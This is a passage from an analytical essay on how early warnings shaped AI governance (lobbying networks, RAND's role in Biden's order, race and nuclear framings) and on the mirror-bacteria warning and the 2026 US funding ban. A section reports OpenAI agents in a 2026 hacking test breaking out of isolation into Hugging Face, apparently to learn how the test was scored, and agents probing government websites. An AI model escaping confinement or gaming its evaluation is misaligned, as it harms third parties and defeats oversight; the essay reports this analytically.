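Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the focus on extinction would steer Congress away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. She and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, also thought that government licences for advanced AI, the network's favourite proposal, would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. The network had close personal ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in the company, and Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, was married to its president.

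Those named disputed most of this. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said strict rules for the most advanced models would cost the big companies most and so help smaller ones. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy. Clark, of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners". Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said it did not pursue particular policies, choose fellows' offices or screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophes, though it also said it valued ideological diversity.

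*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) described the influence as covert, which is partly fair. Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, had sent a draft licensing plan to about 40 congressional staff and asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the draft was unfinished. But Horizon listed its fellows on its website.

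The outcome in Congress counts against the more alarming accounts. The network had staff in the right offices and a finished proposal, and senators from both parties supported licensing, yet Congress passed no licensing law. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page written for donors, reports that everyone who completed the fellowship remained in policy or public service. In Ord's terms, the money achieved growth, but it did not produce the law its recipients wanted.

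The network had more success with the White House. In December 2023, a second Politico investigation found that RAND had helped draft Biden's executive order. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, telling staff in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" an order expected the following week. A RAND spokesman described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Senator Ted Cruz, writing for the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), cited Politico's finding that RAND had supplied substantial written drafts, especially for the section on reporting requirements. He added that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress.

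Cruz's letter is partisan, and he wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. The match between the recommendations and the order is weaker evidence than it looks, because the official testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, and RAND may have known by then what the draft contained. Still, RAND did not deny helping, and this is the best evidence in the case of direct influence on a legal text.

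Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the Biden White House, and Matheny had been CSET's first director. Officials may have simply asked former colleagues they trusted. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* concedes that ties to CSET do not show that the think tank or its donors dictated anyone's opinions. Congress was still suspicious, and that December the House science committee wrote to NIST about how research from groups like RAND might affect the agency's work on AI safety, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023).

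### How the warnings helped to create the laboratories

The first cohort's largest effect may have been helping DeepMind find early investors, which some of them did not want. In 2010 Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an investor and one of the Singularity Institute's main donors, at the institute's annual conference. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky, also invested.

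Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Musk, who was alarmed by Bostrom's book and did not trust Google with advanced AI, helped start OpenAI in 2015. Altman had recommended the book on his blog that February. In 2021 former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic, with money from Tallinn and Moskovitz. Three of the leading laboratories therefore owe part of their early funding or motivation to people who feared the AI that such laboratories might build.

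In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up human-level AI. He said that Yudkowsky had interested "many of us" in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was probably teasing an opponent, and he had reason to suggest that even his critics had contributed to his company. But his claim about DeepMind fits other accounts. Yudkowsky has condemned the founding of OpenAI.

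This resembles Szilárd's experience with the letter to Roosevelt, and the same doubt applies. Google already had its own large AI group by 2012, when a neural network from the University of Toronto won an important image-recognition contest. Google researchers introduced the design behind today's chatbots in 2017. Advanced AI would very likely have arrived without the warnings, perhaps a few years later and from companies whose leaders worried less about it. It is hard to say whether that would have been better or worse, and people in the field disagree.

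### What survived until October 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. Both safety institutes survived, but their governments dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The statutes have lasted better. The EU's duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations began to apply in August 2025. The following month California enacted SB 53, which kept the revoked order's threshold of 10^26 and requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Three of the 2023 paper's authors had reviewed a draft of the California report that the state's legislators drew on. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, despite an order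 Trump had issued that month against state AI laws. According to Rubin, the act requires transparency and incident reports and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. These laws are consistent with Freitas-Groff's finding that laws tend to stay once they pass, though they are too recent to be strong evidence for it.

Voluntary promises were easier to change. In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, it dropped that commitment for cases where it lacked a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. That September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press. But OpenAI was responding to an incident, and a company whose staff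 had never read Bostrom might well have done the same.

The federal government came closest to a new rule in May 2026, when, according to the campaign group Encode, the White House was considering an order requiring government testing and approval of AI models before their release. Anthropic's model Mythos had raised fears about cyberattacks. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser, compared the plan to the approval of new drugs. The plan resembled the licensing that Anderljung and colleagues had discussed three years earlier. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, until recently the White House's adviser on AI, lobbied Trump against signing, and that he backed off.

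In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

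### Early ideas or company wealth

The companies' present wealth and expertise explain fairly well how strong the rules are. Governments adopted or kept measures that put a manageable burden on the companies, such as publishing a framework or reporting an incident. Licences, compulsory approval and an agreed pause would have burdened them much more, and no American government has imposed any of them. The companies also hold much of the expertise, and Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that regulators would depend on private firms for technical knowledge and might end up favouring them, although a third of those authors had company ties themselves.

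Wealth explains the content of the rules less well. Most industries do not voluntarily list the ways their products might kill large numbers of people, and the first AI companies to do so were the ones closest to the early debate. When policymakers in Washington wanted proposals in 2023, they had few specialists of their own, as both Zwetsloot and his critics told Politico. The organisations the second cohort had built could supply drafts and staff within months. Drafting took little time, but it would have been hard to train and place that many people after policymakers had started looking for proposals.

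In 2023 a philanthropic network could place specialists in Congress more easily than most companies could. By May 2026, according to *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) by the advocacy group Revolving Door Project, technology and cryptocurrency interests held most of the seats on the president's council of science advisers, which had only one scientist. Richer people who arrived later seem to have diluted the network's early influence.

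This gives the weak claim some support. People with similar proposals and similar standing got reporting requirements into an executive order in 2023 but could not get an approval requirement into one in 2026. The comparison is imperfect because the second proposal was more demanding and the president had changed. Under the September accord, the six companies accept an outside auditor. The 2023 paper had listed independent scrutiny among its minimum standards, but it had also concluded that self-regulation would probably not be enough without government enforcement, which the accord does not provide.

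## Which early assumptions about AI lasted

The White House accord of September 2026 leaves six technology companies largely responsible for controlling their own AI. The belief that developers should take the lead in governing AI is almost ten years old. It has outlasted many specific proposals, as have the beliefs that AI is a race, that nuclear weapons are a good guide to it, and that the main danger is a catastrophe caused by future systems. If people still hold a belief because it came first, early participants gained real influence by stating it, but people who hold it because it is correct, or because it suits a government or a company, would probably have reached it anyway.

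### Developers and the terms of governance

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute invited AI researchers, executives and academics to Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA. Groups that had worried about AI for years were well represented. All three founders of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk gave talks or joined panels (CSER, 2017), and Bostrom's institute also sent people.

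The meeting produced the 23 principles listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Under them, developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety, and should plan for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact. They give designers and builders "a responsibility and opportunity" to shape the moral effects of advanced AI. No principle proposes a regulator, and the one that mentions policymakers recommends only "constructive and healthy exchange" with researchers. In 2018 California's legislature passed a resolution that supported the principles but imposed no duties.

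Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the 2017 meeting repeated the main fault of the 1975 one by letting the people who develop a technology decide what the public should discuss. They also point out that publicly funded scientists led the 1975 meeting, unlike the 2017 one. Paul Berg warned in 2008 that it would be too late for this approach once company scientists dominated a field. Many of the 1975 organisers had met again in 2000, with lawyers, philosophers and officials, and the group had concluded that the old model no longer suited genetics, partly because of commercial interests. The Future of Life Institute revived the model for AI in 2017, when companies already employed many of the leading researchers.

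Blue and Hogan name several critics who were missing from the conference and the list of signatories. They include Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who showed a year later that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with light-skinned men. No principle mentions discrimination or AI's energy use, but some cover privacy, civil liberties and the use of AI in courts, so the principles were less remote from present problems than Blue and Hogan suggest. Within weeks, Hibbard (2017) objected in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that the two transparency principles covered only harmful failures and judicial decisions, and wanted developers to disclose what their advanced systems were for and how they worked.

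Leach looked for similar beliefs in six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. She classified the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped short passages by theme. Industry witnesses and senators kept returning to the ideas that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies building it are advancing American values. Leach argues that these ideas made light regulation seem sensible and limits on development seem futile or un-American.

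Her best evidence is that qualifications disappeared from one hearing to the next. At the first, Sam Altman said that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also dismissed a pause, saying "I don't think it's going to happen".

The study is less convincing about where senators got their ideas. Leach describes them as taking up what industry said, but in one of her main examples a senator spoke first. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, and the chief scientist of the chip company NVIDIA used the same image at the third. Leach does not report how often each theme came up. She writes that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, but in her appendix she labels eight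 of the 21 witnesses as technology industry and another five as partly or formerly so. Industry was the largest group on either count. But Blumenthal himself proposed licences for advanced AI in September 2023, so a senator could think AI was unstoppable and still want strict rules.

In 2026 the assumption still guides federal policy in the United States, where the accord is voluntary. It affects policy much less in the European Union, where the law imposes duties that many developers opposed. The assumption seems strongest where the largest developers are based, which suggests that their influence matters more than anything said at Asilomar in 2017.

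### The race

Early participants mostly talked about a race in order to prevent one. Researchers at Bostrom's institute published a model in 2013 of how competing teams might skimp on safety, and the 2017 principles asked developers to avoid this. That November, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) finished *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They warned that even talking about a race, like a real race, could encourage developers to cut corners and make conflict more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI development that would promote cooperation.

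Governments had their own reasons to use the language of racing. *Killer Apps* (2019), an article from the American security think tank CNAS, cites Vladimir Putin's 2017 statement that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world" and China's goal of leading the field by 2030. The article calls the idea of an AI arms race a mistaken view of the risks.

Such objections had little effect. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that can do most mental work as well as people. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan that, according to RealClearWorld's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), treated the technology as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. In September 2026 the president still said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

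China has probably not been racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that it does not yet appear bent on doing so. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger claim, that the story of a US–China race began as "a fiction" and that the actual race is between companies, most of them American. But the same paper cites a Bank of China announcement of a trillion yuan of investment. China is clearly competing to make and sell AI, even if its government does not have the goal Americans attribute to it.

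Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted less racing so that developers would take more care, but American politicians now use the race as a reason to regulate less, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The paper quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces much of this argument to technology companies and investors, who have made it in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. One of those investors, Marc Andreessen, wrote in an essay against safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese dominance.

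The story leaves out the dangers of winning, or of nearly winning. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments could go to war, each believing it had the advantage. They also think the leading country could lose control of what it had built. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which even safety work can increase the total risk, because it encourages competitors to release less mature systems sooner. In the model, competition is especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched.

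### The nuclear comparison

People in the early AI debate often studied the physicists of the 1940s. The comparison between AI and nuclear technology later spread to companies and governments. In 2023 Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. Some people objected to the comparison early on. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) said AI was more like electricity or the combustion engine than a nuclear device.

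Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history, and selected 43 studies. The earlier studies mostly examined the first attempts to control fission. More recent ones tend to look at treaties, inspections and the regulation of power stations, and several try to adapt a specific nuclear arrangement to AI.

| Nuclear arrangement | Proposed equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
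|---|---|---|
| IAEA inspections | An international inspectorate | Software is harder to monitor than uranium, and governments disagree about the risks |
| Control of bomb fuel | Control of advanced chips | Chips emit no radiation, and people can copy a trained model |
| Treaty limiting the spread of nuclear weapons | Limited spread of advanced AI, with shared benefits | It could entrench the advantage of the countries that already have it |
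| American help to rivals with nuclear safety | Sharing AI safety technology | Complex technology requires trust, because sharing it can reveal secrets |

Critics say AI and nuclear technology are too different for such borrowing. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and no event has alarmed governments as Hiroshima did. Hatz replies that even a loose comparison can be useful, because a precedent that would fail for AI is still informative and old plans for international control make bold proposals easier to discuss. She cites Toby Ord's study of the wartime bomb project, in which Soviet spies obtained key ideas despite very tight security. Ord concluded that a leading AI developer should not leave safety research until the last stage, because rivals would be close behind.

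Her defence is reasonable, but her choice of works favours it. She included only works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history, so writers who thought that history offered few lessons were less likely to be among the 43.

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons has affected proposals more than law. Hatz notes that the EU's AI Act draws on product safety rules. No government has created an IAEA for AI, and American controls on chip exports are probably the closest thing to nuclear practice. The comparison can also support opposite policies, either a crash programme like the Manhattan Project or an international authority like the one proposed in the Baruch Plan. Its early use did not commit policymakers to either.

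### Future catastrophe and present harm

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) traces the usual argument for expecting catastrophe from AI to the British mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and to Bostrom's 2014 book. In this argument, AI systems improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than people, and their goals turn out to be incompatible with human survival. El Louadi questions each step. By May 2023 the conclusion was respectable enough that Altman and two of the most cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

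Participants in the early debate said much less about who was being harmed by existing AI. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made this criticism in 2024 in the journal *First Monday*. They traced the wish to build human-level AI to a group of movements, including effective altruism and longtermism (the view that protecting the distant future is a key moral priority). They linked some of these movements' ideas to twentieth-century eugenics. They thought the language of safety helped companies avoid responsibility for discrimination and the concentration of power. They also argued on engineering grounds that people can test a system built for a defined task but have no specification against which to test one meant to do everything.

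In the same issue, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety field's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions to learn how the field sustains itself. They concluded that these activities had created a community whose members reinforce one another's beliefs and carry them into companies, universities and government. The community they describe resembles the expert networks in Haas's account.

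The engineering argument is stronger than the historical one, because a belief with disreputable origins can still be true. Ahmed and colleagues plausibly explain how concern about catastrophe could persist whether or not it was justified. But most academic fields train recruits and reward work their members admire, so the explanation does not show that this field is mistaken.

Other critics worry more about what governments neglect. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane told eolas Magazine that regulation was becoming too focused on hypothetical risks and measures such as compute thresholds. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticises governments for setting up taskforces on future systems while workers facing algorithmic surveillance depend on outdated laws. It acknowledges that President Biden's 2023 order on AI also mentioned civil rights, labour and discrimination.

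### Lazar's technological horizon

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2025) defends looking ahead as far as a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they now know about AI and society. Within that range, an ethicist takes existing institutions roughly as they are, imagines a plausible extension of today's systems, and asks which of its features would create hazards or opportunities. The ethicist doesn't try to predict how everything will turn out. For example, AI agents that carry out long tasks for their users will enter an economy dominated by a few online platforms, so they may concentrate power further. Designers can work on that risk even though it may not happen.

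Lazar thinks such work is most useful when a technology is advancing fast, can reach the public soon after a discovery, could turn out very well or very badly, and can still be influenced. He notes that Google's original search method took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of people, whereas by 2010 advances in predicting clicks on advertisements could go from a conference paper to 700 million Facebook users within months. This speed matters for the Collingridge dilemma because a technology that spreads by software update leaves little time between the first evidence of harm and widespread use.

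Lazar rejects the complaint that attention to future risks must take attention away from present ones, and says only evidence can settle whether it does. He also credits early work with reducing a present harm, discrimination by decision-making software. Researchers warned of it, proposed remedies and argued against using the worst systems, and the damage has so far been smaller than their papers might have led people to expect. Lazar offers no comparison with a place where nobody gave such warnings, so it is hard to tell how much the researchers reduced the damage.

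Lazar's defence applies less well to the people who first warned about AI. He says that speculating beyond the horizon is probably a bad strategy in general, and he criticises much of the theory of extinction risk for deducing the end of humanity from the properties of AI alone. He thinks highly transformative AI may now be within the horizon, because today's leading companies will probably build it from systems like the present ones, in a society much like ours. None of this was clear in 2000, when Yudkowsky co-founded his institute. Starting from existing systems also avoids much of Nordmann's objection to treating a merely possible technology as if it were real, but the people who first warned about AI had no such systems to start from.

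### The incidents of 2026

Some evidence has since come from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, and that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

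This arguably resembles what people who had worried about AI since the 2000s described. They had argued that a capable system might pursue its goal in ways its designers never intended, and that it would be hard to confine. Most AI researchers at the time considered the subject remote.

However, the break-in supports only part of the early argument. It shows that agents can get around their restrictions, but it doesn't show that systems will improve themselves without limit or kill everybody. It also fits what Gebru and Torres said about testing, since the agents broke out during an evaluation. The victim was a real company, so the break-in is hard to classify as a hypothetical future harm. The incident suggests that the two sides could agree on more than they do, at least about holding developers responsible when their tests go wrong.

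### The changes of name in 2025

Some governments dropped the word "safety" easily, which suggests that the early concern with catastrophe had not become locked in. Britain held an AI Safety Summit in 2023, but France called a later meeting in the series, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration.

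A few days later Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its own institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on the most serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name in June, but the institute's tasks still included work on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical weapons. Both governments changed the names and some of the politics but kept much of the testing for catastrophic misuse.

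When governments in both countries lost interest in safety, work on discrimination lost ground too. If the main problem were that concern about catastrophe crowds out concern about present harms, as some have complained, that work should have gained ground. The test is imperfect because the new American administration was hostile to work on discrimination for its own reasons, but the result supports Lazar's view that the two causes need not compete.

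By May 2026 safety was back on the agenda, and the White House was considering the approval requirement that Trump then dropped. Axios reported that the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, and the White House accord followed days later. New capabilities and accidents seem to have revived concern about safety more than the old arguments did, roughly as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict.

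### Why an assumption persists

Comparing countries where different people started the debate can help tell these explanations apart. China's early binding rules on AI, which took effect in 2022 and 2023, covered recommendation algorithms and generated content. In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that included the risk of AI trying to take control from humans. If Chinese experts came to that concern from their own evidence, it is probably not just left over from the early Western debate. But they could read Bostrom in translation for years before that, so the two debates were not independent.

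Another test is to see what happens when a belief stops serving the people who promoted it. The belief in a race with China has partly been tested this way. In September 2026 Dario Amodei and Altman, whose companies had benefited from fear of China, both said that developers should pace their work. Trump was still talking about winning two days after Amodei's essay appeared. The belief therefore doesn't depend on the support of those two companies, though it still suits others. Mark Zuckerberg had called in August for measures to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A harder test would be for the United States to have good evidence that China was holding back. If American officials kept racing anyway, it would be difficult to argue that they were only responding to the facts.

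Critics have long said that companies talk about catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful. That was plausible in 2023, when such talk required little sacrifice, but it is less plausible as a full explanation now that OpenAI has interrupted its own training over safety. Whether the concern is correct is a separate question, and depends partly on how often agents exceed their instructions as developers improve their methods. The early argument would be harder to defend if this became rarer while the systems became more capable, but critics would have to take more of it seriously if the behaviour became more common despite serious efforts to prevent it.

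The belief that developers should set the terms may have lasted because of the influence of early debate. The main alternative explanation is that governments defer to companies because only the companies understand the systems. If so, a government that hired its own specialists should begin to write its own rules. Britain has employed such specialists since 2023 and still has no law on advanced AI, so a lack of knowledge is probably not the main reason it has left so much to the companies.

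## Mirror life, a debate begun at least a decade ahead

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Known life nearly always uses only one of the two, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and a bacterium built entirely from them would be a mirror bacterium. No one has made one yet. In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries said that mirror bacteria should not be made, and in July 2026 the US government barred federal funding for doing so.

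### Why a mirror bacterium could be dangerous

A mirror bacterium's parts would fit one another, so on its own it would work as well as the ordinary bacterium it was copied from. The danger is that its parts would not fit those of ordinary living things. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, 38 scientists, including Adamala and Agashe, begin their argument with the immune system, which recognises invaders largely by the handedness of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the enzymes that normally cut up an invader's proteins, and did not reliably trigger antibody production. A mirror bacterium that entered through a scratch might therefore multiply unchecked. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people.

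Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who helped lead the group, is "absolutely 100 percent sure" of this, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025). Many microbes that eat ordinary bacteria might not be able to eat mirror bacteria either.

Food would be a mirror bacterium's main weakness, since most sugars and amino acids in nature have the wrong handedness for it. Some nutrients have no handedness, however, and *E. coli* can grow on those alone. A mirror strain would spread if it divided faster than it died. If it divided at rate b and died at rate d, its numbers after t days would be the starting number times e^((b − d)t). Nobody has measured either rate for a mirror strain, so the figures here are invented. Suppose that b and d are both 1 per day for the ordinary bacteria in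 a pond, so that their numbers stay level. A poorly fed mirror strain might have a b of only 0.4. If it had few enemies and its d was 0.1, it would still double every 2.3 days and multiply a thousandfold in 23. If its d was 0.5, it would die out.

Biologists in 1975 relied on weakened bacteria to make risky experiments safe. Adamala and colleagues think this would not be enough for mirror bacteria, because someone could remove the weakness or use the same method to make bacteria without it. They also doubt that anyone could spread mirror antibiotics or mirror viruses widely enough to protect wild plants and animals.

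The scientists who signed the warning wrote that the ability to make mirror life was probably at least a decade away. The usual range of 10 to 30 years comes from their technical report, according to Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026). On the most obvious route, biologists would first learn to build an ordinary bacterium from lifeless parts, then repeat the procedure with mirror parts. Neither stage is close to complete. But in 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations, although it was not alive in the usual sense. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who signed the warning, thinks a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already make a start from published work, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*.

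### The first warning and the grants of 2019

Chemists announced the first mirror-image protein in 1992. Other chemists, at Purdue University, responded in *Science* that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life", and that anyone hoping to make life should think about this before starting. If the 10-to-30-year estimate is right, their warning came 42 to 62 years before the technology. *Wired* magazine raised the danger again in 2010, but neither warning had much visible effect.

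Ornes (2026), in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, describes a four-day meeting in Virginia in February 2019, where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists gathered to suggest daring projects to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research. They chose mirror bacteria. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," recalled John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who was there.

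The National Science Foundation then funded work whose aims included learning to "safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to its award record (2019). UC San Diego's *Researchers ‘Handed’ $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis* put the grant at $4 million. The award record shows $2.8 million for San Diego, so the rest probably went to partners elsewhere. Public funders in China and Germany also paid for mirror biology. The American team also promised to assess "the risks and rewards of mirror life". Three of the scientists who shared the grant, Neal Devaraj, Farren Isaacs and Kate Adamala, signed the warning five years later.

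### How the second warning came about

Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later paid for AI specialists in Congress, had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. Someone there suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 the foundation began funding Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist whose biosecurity work included mirror life. Esvelt had already helped invent a way to spread a genetic change through a whole wild species, and then argued for restraint in using it.

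Esvelt took his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, over dinner in February 2022, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't, so he asked ecologists and immunologists he knew, and they couldn't either. By early 2024 a larger group was asking experts to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Relman and a scientist from Open Philanthropy visited Glass, who at first thought the danger couldn't be real. Glass later said he had started "feeling ill" as he realised where twenty years of his work might lead.

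The group briefed officials at the White House, the United Nations and several research funders before it published. The article appeared online on 12 December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. The article recommended that governments not permit research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and that funders say they won't pay for it. It also recommended that nobody make a full mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell.

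### Why the second warning had more effect

The debate began when it did partly because mirror life had become more feasible. Chemists had one mirror protein in 1992, and by 2024 they could make large, working ones and long pieces of mirror DNA. Relman says the danger was almost purely theoretical twenty years ago. But this progress does not explain why some of the same people sought money for mirror cells in 2019 and opposed them in 2024, when the cells were still at least ten years away. Between those dates, people with different training had considered the risks. According to Glass, the 2019 meeting included no immunologists or infectious disease specialists.

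The signatories' standing must also have helped. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, they included 16 members of national academies and two Nobel laureates. It probably mattered more that several had wanted to make mirror cells themselves. They had something to lose by giving up the research, and critics could hardly accuse them of not understanding it. The Purdue chemists had also published in *Science*, so publishing in a prestigious journal was not enough.

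The technical report gave officials something to check, but its length mostly reflects the labour behind it. Much of the argument rests on established biology, and a determined group could have written a good part of it years earlier. Nobody had, because it required chemists, immunologists and ecologists to spend months on a problem outside their normal work. Open Philanthropy's money therefore seems to have mattered most, since it paid for someone to pursue the question before any expert was alarmed. The Venter Institute says it received no funding for the research, so the money did not simply buy signatures. However, a foundation that looks for catastrophes is more likely than most to find one, which is a reason for people outside the network to check the result.

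The scientists' request also required little sacrifice. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria, which appear to have few benefits, with nuclear weapons, which gave countries a strategic advantage. (It also says that experts raised the alarm about nuclear weapons only once they were in use, which overlooks earlier warnings by Szilárd and Bohr.) No company sells mirror bacteria, and the signatories do not believe that anyone is now actively trying to make them. The San Diego grant had run out in August 2023. Most funders gave up nothing when they promised not to support mirror organisms, much like the governments that declared the seabed common property in 1970.

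### The responses and their legal force

Ireland records most of the early responses. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, published in The Straits Times by organisers of a conference in Singapore, covers the later ones.

| Date | Who responded | Position | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Signatories at the Asilomar anniversary conference | Nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks | None |
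| October 2025 | UKRI, Britain's main public research funder | Lists mirror biology among subjects with potential for misuse | Guidance to researchers |
| November 2025 | Renaissance Philanthropy, an American organisation | Will not fund research towards mirror organisms | Covers only its own funding |
| By February 2026 | UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Recommends a precautionary global moratorium | Advice |
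| March 2026 | UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | Calls the risks "extraordinarily high" and proposes a global forum | Advice |
| July 2026 | US government | Bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms | Binds recipients of federal research money |
| July 2026 | RAND | Urges the United States to prevent mirror life everywhere, beginning with talks with China | Advice |
| September 2026 | Organisers of the Singapore conference | Want global rules and screening of orders for synthetic DNA | None |

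The American rule is the only one in the table with penalties. It appears in a footnote to the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July. The policy forbids federal support for seven kinds of experiment that make microbes more dangerous, and the footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to the first kind. Researchers who fail to recognise and report forbidden work may lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Agencies have 180 days to explain how they will apply the policy.

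The footnote is good evidence that the 2024 warning had an effect. President Trump had ordered the policy in May 2025 because of long-standing fears about laboratory-made pathogens, which covid had increased. Mirror life has no connection with covid, and a mirror bacterium is not a more dangerous version of an existing germ, so it fits the category awkwardly. Officials would hardly have thought of it if scientists had not spent the previous two years talking about it. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes about risky virus research, calls the footnote "excellent" and in line with the thinking of many signatories. The signatories had a specific request ready when the government took up the policy for other reasons.

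The rule applies only to work that depends on federal money. Universities that receive such money must report forbidden research paid for by others, but the policy only encourages them to stop it. A company with no federal funding can ignore the policy, as companies could ignore the NIH guidelines of 1976. The policy says that Congress would have to act to stop research the rule doesn't cover. No government had banned mirror life by law as of September, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the American policy. The Biological Weapons Convention presumably already forbids making a mirror bacterium as a weapon, but it permits peaceful research.

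### Doubts about the danger

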